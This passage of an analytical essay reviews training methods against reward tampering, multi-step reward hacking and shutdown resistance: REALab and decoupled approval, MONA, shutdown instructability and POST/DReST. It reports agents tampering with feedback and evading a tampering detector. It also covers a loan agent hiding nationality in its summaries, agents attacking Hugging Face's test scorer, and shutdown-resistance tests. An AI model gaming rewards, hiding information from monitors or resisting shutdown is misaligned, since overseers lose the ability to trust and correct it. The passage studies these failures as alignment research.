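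An experimenter could measure how much of this uncertainty arises in practice by training many models in a simulator until they behave indistinguishably, then making a change for which the theorem allows more than one choice. If the models disagreed, the theorem would describe a practical problem for safety testing. If they nearly always agreed, developers could rely on regularities in training that the theorem does not account for, at least for similar models and changes. The CoinRun agents are a partial example, because their success in training was compatible with two goals, and only moving the coin showed which one described them.

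## Have formal definitions produced training methods that work?

Besides predicting what a trained agent will do, developers want to train agents that don't tamper with their feedback, cheat over several steps or resist shutdown. Researchers have designed methods for each of these aims alongside a formal definition. In some cases they used the definition to work out what to change in the training algorithm, but in others they could have invented the same method without it.

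### A reward the agent can pick up and carry

In an ordinary simulator, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that carries the reward to the agent, so the agent cannot tamper with it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) removed this channel in *REALab*, a 3D environment from DeepMind that stores feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor. The simulator writes a value by moving one block, and the agent learns from the distance it reads. Because the agent can also push and carry the blocks, it can change its own reward.

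REALab was developed together with a mathematical model, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process. In this model, a supervisor gives true feedback, but the agent receives a version that may have changed, depending on the state of the world. The agent's final score comes from the true reward, which it never sees. This separates defining the task from teaching it, whereas a single reward function usually does both.

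The match between theory and experiment is unusually close, since every term in the model corresponds to an object in the simulator. The simulator is less complete as a model of embedded agency, because the feedback is inside the simulated world but the agent's own program is not. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish deliberate tampering from accidentally bumping into a block, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

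*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a two-part training method in this environment. In the first part, the supervisor gives approval instead of rewards, scoring each action for its overall consequences, including distant ones. The agent then only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, so it gains nothing by arranging better scores for later. But it can still gain from an action that tampers with the feedback immediately.

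The second part, decoupling, deals with that. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score. Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. If it currently chooses each action half the time, its average scores are as follows.

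| | Score for working | Score for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Agent asks about the action it took | 1 | 10 |
| Agent asks about an independently drawn action | 6 | 5 |

Now pressing the button raises both actions' scores equally, so working keeps its 1-point lead. Uesato and colleagues prove this in general for corruption that adds the same amount whatever the question. The standard policy-gradient method responds, on average, only to differences between actions, so the corruption cancels out.

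Q-learning needs a further correction because the agent requests feedback more often on actions it already favours. Without the correction, the agent can end up tampering even though it receives the same feedback as the corrected version. An influence diagram that used this feedback as the utility would not distinguish between the two. Uesato and colleagues therefore defined an algorithm's incentives by the policy it converges to and the direction in which each update moves the policy, without assuming a utility function.

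In the main test, the agent had to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then open a door to reach a large one worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
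| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The baseline agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% presumably reflects accidents. The best decoupled agent tampered no more than the baseline. Approval without decoupling removed most of the tampering, and the agents that used it tampered only when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling and the correction each reduced tampering further, as the theory predicted. Each result averages only two training runs, though these usually differed by less than 3 percentage points.

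When developers penalise tampering directly, an agent can learn to evade detection. The detector flagged 98% of episodes from an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee assumes that the corruption is the same for every question, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose an assistant can flatter its supervisor into approving of flattery. Flattery should score 0 and work should score 1, but a supervisor who has just been flattered gives flattery 10. If the assistant flatters half the time, flattery averages 5 and scores higher than work even with decoupling. If it flatters less than 10% of the time, flattery averages less than 1 and work scores higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the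 method may similarly still work when such actions are rare enough, and that this may help explain its success in REALab, where their assumption does not strictly hold either. They also gave the agent an accurate simulated supervisor, a network trained on the true rewards. Real supervisors would find it harder to score actions whose results they never see.

In 2014, Paul Christiano informally proposed the general idea of learning from approval of actions the agent might take. The formal analysis added the rule for choosing which action to ask about and showed why Q-learning needed a correction. The useful mathematics was a convergence proof rather than a causal diagram.

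Agents now try to tamper outside simulated apple orchards too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that they seemed to be trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked rather than to steal answers. In a summary with the same title, Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning. An influence diagram with the score as utility would have shown a path from an agent's actions through the scorer to its score, so it would have admitted an incentive to control the scorer, and information about the scorer could have been valuable. But the same is true of almost any automatically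 scored test, so the diagram would have justified precautions without predicting this attack. The agents were also influenced by a false belief that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, which an accurate diagram of the test would have left out. And some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which makes no sense for an agent that values only its own score. METR did not investigate how this behaviour arose in training, so its findings do not establish what the agents had learned to value.

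### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In REALab, agents that optimised approval one step at a time did not look for chances to tamper. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this short-sightedness into a training method for language models. They addressed multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired plan with at least two steps, each necessary but not sufficient. Such plans may be too unfamiliar for a human overseer to recognise as bad and penalise.

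Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) credits each action only with its immediate reward and an approval score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits it with all the rewards that follow. The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, and the overseer must give it without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

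One of the test environments, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push only one of two boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn the reward twice.

Suppose that the honest route delivers one box in 5 steps, for a total reward of 0.95, and the hack, which blocks the camera to deliver two boxes, takes 15 steps, for a total of 1.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning will favour the hack. Under MONA, the first step carries the same 0.01 penalty on either route, so the agent's choice depends on the overseer's approval. An overseer who expects the agent to deliver one box will give 0.96 for a push towards the hole, which leaves 4 steps, but only 0.92 for a push towards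 the camera if that would leave 8. The agent therefore pushes towards the hole, even if the overseer has never thought of blocking the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA in three environments. In the first two, the agent was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and each episode had two steps.

| Environment | Task | Result of ordinary reinforcement learning | Result of MONA |
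|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Write tests for a programming problem, then code that has to pass them | Correct but trivial tests, and code that passes them without solving the problem | Lower scores on the agent's own tests, higher scores on hidden ones |
| Loan Application | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Summaries that secretly convey nationality | Decisions about as good as possible without nationality |
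| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into the hole | A blocked camera and two boxes in the hole | One box in the hole |

The comparison is fair because both methods received the same feedback at each step in the language-model environments. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced what the agent learned about the first step.

The loan data created an incentive to cheat, because a decision based on the applicant's nationality would always be right, while one based on cash flow would be right 70% of the time. A second model read the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality, but these penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it stressed stable employment and a small loan.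 When the experimenters changed only the word "Welsh" to "English", it warned of very little disposable income.

Farquhar and colleagues confirmed that nationality was influencing the decisions by changing it and leaving everything else alone. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. This is an intervention in the structural causal model sense, and it closely resembles the test for a response incentive in the example of the university that predicts grades. It is also an obvious experiment for anyone who suspects discrimination, so the formalism deserves little credit for it.

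### What the causal diagrams add to MONA

The paper includes influence diagrams for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA, and a theorem based on the criterion in *Agent Incentives*. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent may have an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward, while a MONA agent may have one only on the action's immediate result and on the reward and approval for that action. The proof is short because no path in the MONA diagram runs from the action through a later state to anything the agent is optimising.

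MONA's algorithm uses no diagram, and its main ideas predate the paper. Farquhar and colleagues credit Christiano's proposal of approval-directed agents and earlier work on rewarding individual steps. They also say that the redesigned recommender in *Agent Incentives* is a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. Farquhar had written about agents' incentives with Carey and Everitt in 2022, so the diagrams may have influenced his thinking before the project began, but the paper doesn't show that they did. Someone who knew only the older proposals could have invented the method.

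The diagram is more useful for predicting when MONA will fail. It shows that the agent still has an incentive to influence the person or model that gives the approval. It can also explain why MONA failed in the loan environment when the experimenters constructed the approval differently. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and used the quality of the resulting decision as the approval. This created a new path from the summary through the copy's decision to the approval. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the copy responded to that tone.

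The diagram can also give false reassurance. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well each loan decision will turn out. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a good result, and so raise the overseer's approval of the agent. Because the overseer uses only predictions, no path runs from the actual decision to the approval, and the theorem still rules out an incentive to control that decision. Training would still reward the first step of the hack. Developers care whether the agent influences later events, and the theorem only addresses its reasons for doing so.

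Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot straightforwardly prove that short-sighted optimisation rules out any class of reward hacks. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good on its own. They think this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for hacks, since most plans that look good but turn out badly are hard to find by accident. Lengthening the agent's horizon is also not a simple way to trade safety for performance. In one of their examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

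Trained models can depart far from the behavior their incentives favor. In one loan experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. An optimal agent would have mentioned it openly, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid it, probably because it was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. That reluctance probably affected what the model learned more than the monitor did.

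In a fourth environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent valued the item more highly in exactly half the auctions, so both would have earned more by letting the one with the higher value win at a low price. Trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents tried several ways to coordinate, including codes hidden in their bids, but always went back to competing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to difficulties with the training set-up and treat the experiment as inconclusive. An influence diagram would have shown that coordination could raise both agents' earnings, but not that these agents would fail to learn it.

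MONA also does not guarantee what a trained model will value. A model that acquired its own goals in earlier training may carry out multi-step hacks that its present training doesn't encourage. MONA therefore addresses the theorists' concern about what training rewards, but does little about inner misalignment.

### The price of short-sightedness

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't optimise total reward. Sometimes this is harmless or even beneficial, as with the agent that scored lower on its own tests and higher on the hidden ones. But sometimes the agent will miss good plans that people don't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have struggled to learn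 it.

Two theorems in the paper bound the loss. If the approval equals the long-term value of an action under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. It can do better than an imitator because at each step it picks the best action by the expert's standards, even when the expert would have chosen another. Both results assume exact approval scores and perfect optimisation.

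Developers also have to choose the size of a step. MONA doesn't protect against a hack that fits into a single step, such as code that lists the expected test answers, so each step must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues concluded in January 2025 that existing systems probably didn't need the method, because developers could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did serious damage. They advised more monitoring first, which looks rather optimistic after the Hugging Face incident.

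*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact figures for the grid, using data the original team released for neural network agents. Heath then replaced the exact approval scores with those from a learned overseer.

| Agent | Blocks the camera | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
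| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer. Heath, an independent researcher, trained this agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The agent seldom delivered even one box, so it had little chance to learn a longer plan that delivers two. Heath attributes the poor performance to too little optimisation. His overseer was also trained to recognise hacking, which makes the problem easier than the one MONA was meant to solve. A longer run with an overseer that had never seen a blocked camera would be a better test.

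### Agents that accept shutdown

Shutdown is harder to build into a reward. An agent has a reason to prevent shutdown if it earns too little reward for shutting down, and to cause shutdown if it earns too much. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out requirements for a corrigible agent, including that it should assist with its own shutdown and ensure that any agents it has created also shut down.

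One early proposal, utility indifference, gives the agent points to make up for whatever it loses by being shut down. Suppose a robot expects to earn 10 points if it keeps working and would otherwise earn nothing once it is shut down. If it receives 10 points when someone presses the shutdown button, it gains nothing by guarding the button or by pressing it. But if the button is wearing out and repairing it would lower the robot's score by 0.1 points, the robot lets it fail, because it expects 9.9 points with the repair, whether or not anyone presses the button, and 10 without it. For the same reason, it will not give up points to fit a shutdown button to a helper it builds. This is a small case of the robust delegation problem, and it means that indifference to shutdown does not satisfy the requirement about other agents.

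Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt took a different approach in *Human Control* (2023), where they define a property called *shutdown instructability*. It requires the agent to be obedient, which means that it shuts down whenever the person asks. The agent must also ensure that the person is vigilant, which means that the person asks whenever shutdown is needed, and possibly at other times too.

Vigilance matters because an experimenter who measured only obedience could miss the most worrying kind of agent. Suppose shutdown is needed in 100 cases, and the agent keeps its overseer from noticing in 40 of them. The overseer asks for shutdown in the other 60, and the agent complies every time. The agent has obeyed every request but avoided 40% of the needed shutdowns.

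Carey and Everitt point out that obedience and vigilance together are not enough. An agent could make itself indispensable, so that shutting it down would do serious harm and a vigilant person would have no need to request it. Their definition covers assistance with shutdown and the shutdown of other agents that the AI creates, as the 2015 requirements demanded. It still allows other kinds of manipulation, such as influencing the person's mood or instructions on other subjects. The definition reflects much of the original concern, but it describes a goal for designers and does not by itself provide a reward that would produce such an agent. Experimenters could use it now to improve shutdown tests by recording how often an overseer should have intervened, as well as how the model responded when asked to shut down.

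Elliott Thornley's proposal leads more directly to a training method. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues built on it to train agents with *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent may prefer one trajectory, or possible history, to another only if both last equally long. For example, it prefers a long life with four coins to an equally long one with three. It has no preference between a short life with three coins and a long life with three, four or ten. This lack of preference differs from ordinary indifference, which a single extra coin would turn into a preference.

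Cullen and colleagues wanted these agents to choose randomly among the available lengths. They measure this by *Neutrality*,

Neutrality(π) = −Σ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π),

where L is the length of the history under policy π and the sum runs over the possible lengths. If there are two lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the longer 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the longer scores 0. A second measure, *Usefulness*, records how well the agent does its task given the length of its history. The training method, called DReST, reduces the reward for a length that the agent has been choosing often, so that the agent does best by varying its choice and working well in either case. In gridworlds, agents trained in this way came close to the maximum on both measures.

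Thornley's formal condition on preferences clearly led to this training method, since it suggested what to measure and, from that, what to reward. The method didn't need a causal diagram because its ideas come from the philosophical theory of preference.

The experiment is less conclusive about shutdown resistance. An agent that chooses each length half the time still delays its shutdown in half of its runs. Theorists care more about whether it would use resources to make shutdown less likely. An experimenter could test this by letting the agent pay one coin to reduce the chance that someone presses the button. For any given history length, paying would leave the agent one coin poorer, so a POST agent that reasons sensibly about chance should refuse. By similar reasoning, it should also refuse to pay to repair a broken button, so the proposal seems to share a weakness with utility indifference.

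Gridworld agents also learn to randomise because their training rewards it. They may still have a preference in the sense Thornley intended, and the behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Language models, by contrast, start any such training with behaviour already learned from text and earlier instruction. When Palisade Research's shutdown tests appeared to show self-preservation, a clearer instruction removed the resistance. An experimenter who applied DReST to a language model would have to show that the training achieved more than such an instruction does.

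### Diagrams in the prompt

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) uses influence diagrams without additional training. A language-model agent draws a diagram of its task before it acts. It then consults the diagram when it acts, revises it based on what happens, and repeats the process.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a folder to a colleague. The agent might draw one utility node for finishing the task and another for protecting the user's privacy, with arrows from the sending decision to both. If it opens the folder and finds a list of passwords, it can add a chance node for the list and an arrow from that node to the privacy node. The revised diagram gives the agent a reason to leave out the list or ask the user first, and a person can inspect the diagram before the agent sends anything.

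The method takes its concepts directly from Everitt, Ward and their colleagues, but a language model draws the diagram instead of an analyst. The soundness theorems do not ensure that the diagram is accurate or that the model will follow it. If the model overlooks privacy when drawing the diagram, consulting the diagram will not correct the omission. A model with a hidden objective could also draw a harmless diagram and then do something else.

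If agents behave more safely with this prompt, the reason may be its causal structure, or it may be that thinking about harm before acting helps. An experimenter could test these explanations by giving some agents a plain checklist of possible harms that takes equally long to work through, and others the same nodes with the arrows rearranged at random. If agents were just as safe with the wrong arrows, causal reasoning would explain little of the improvement.
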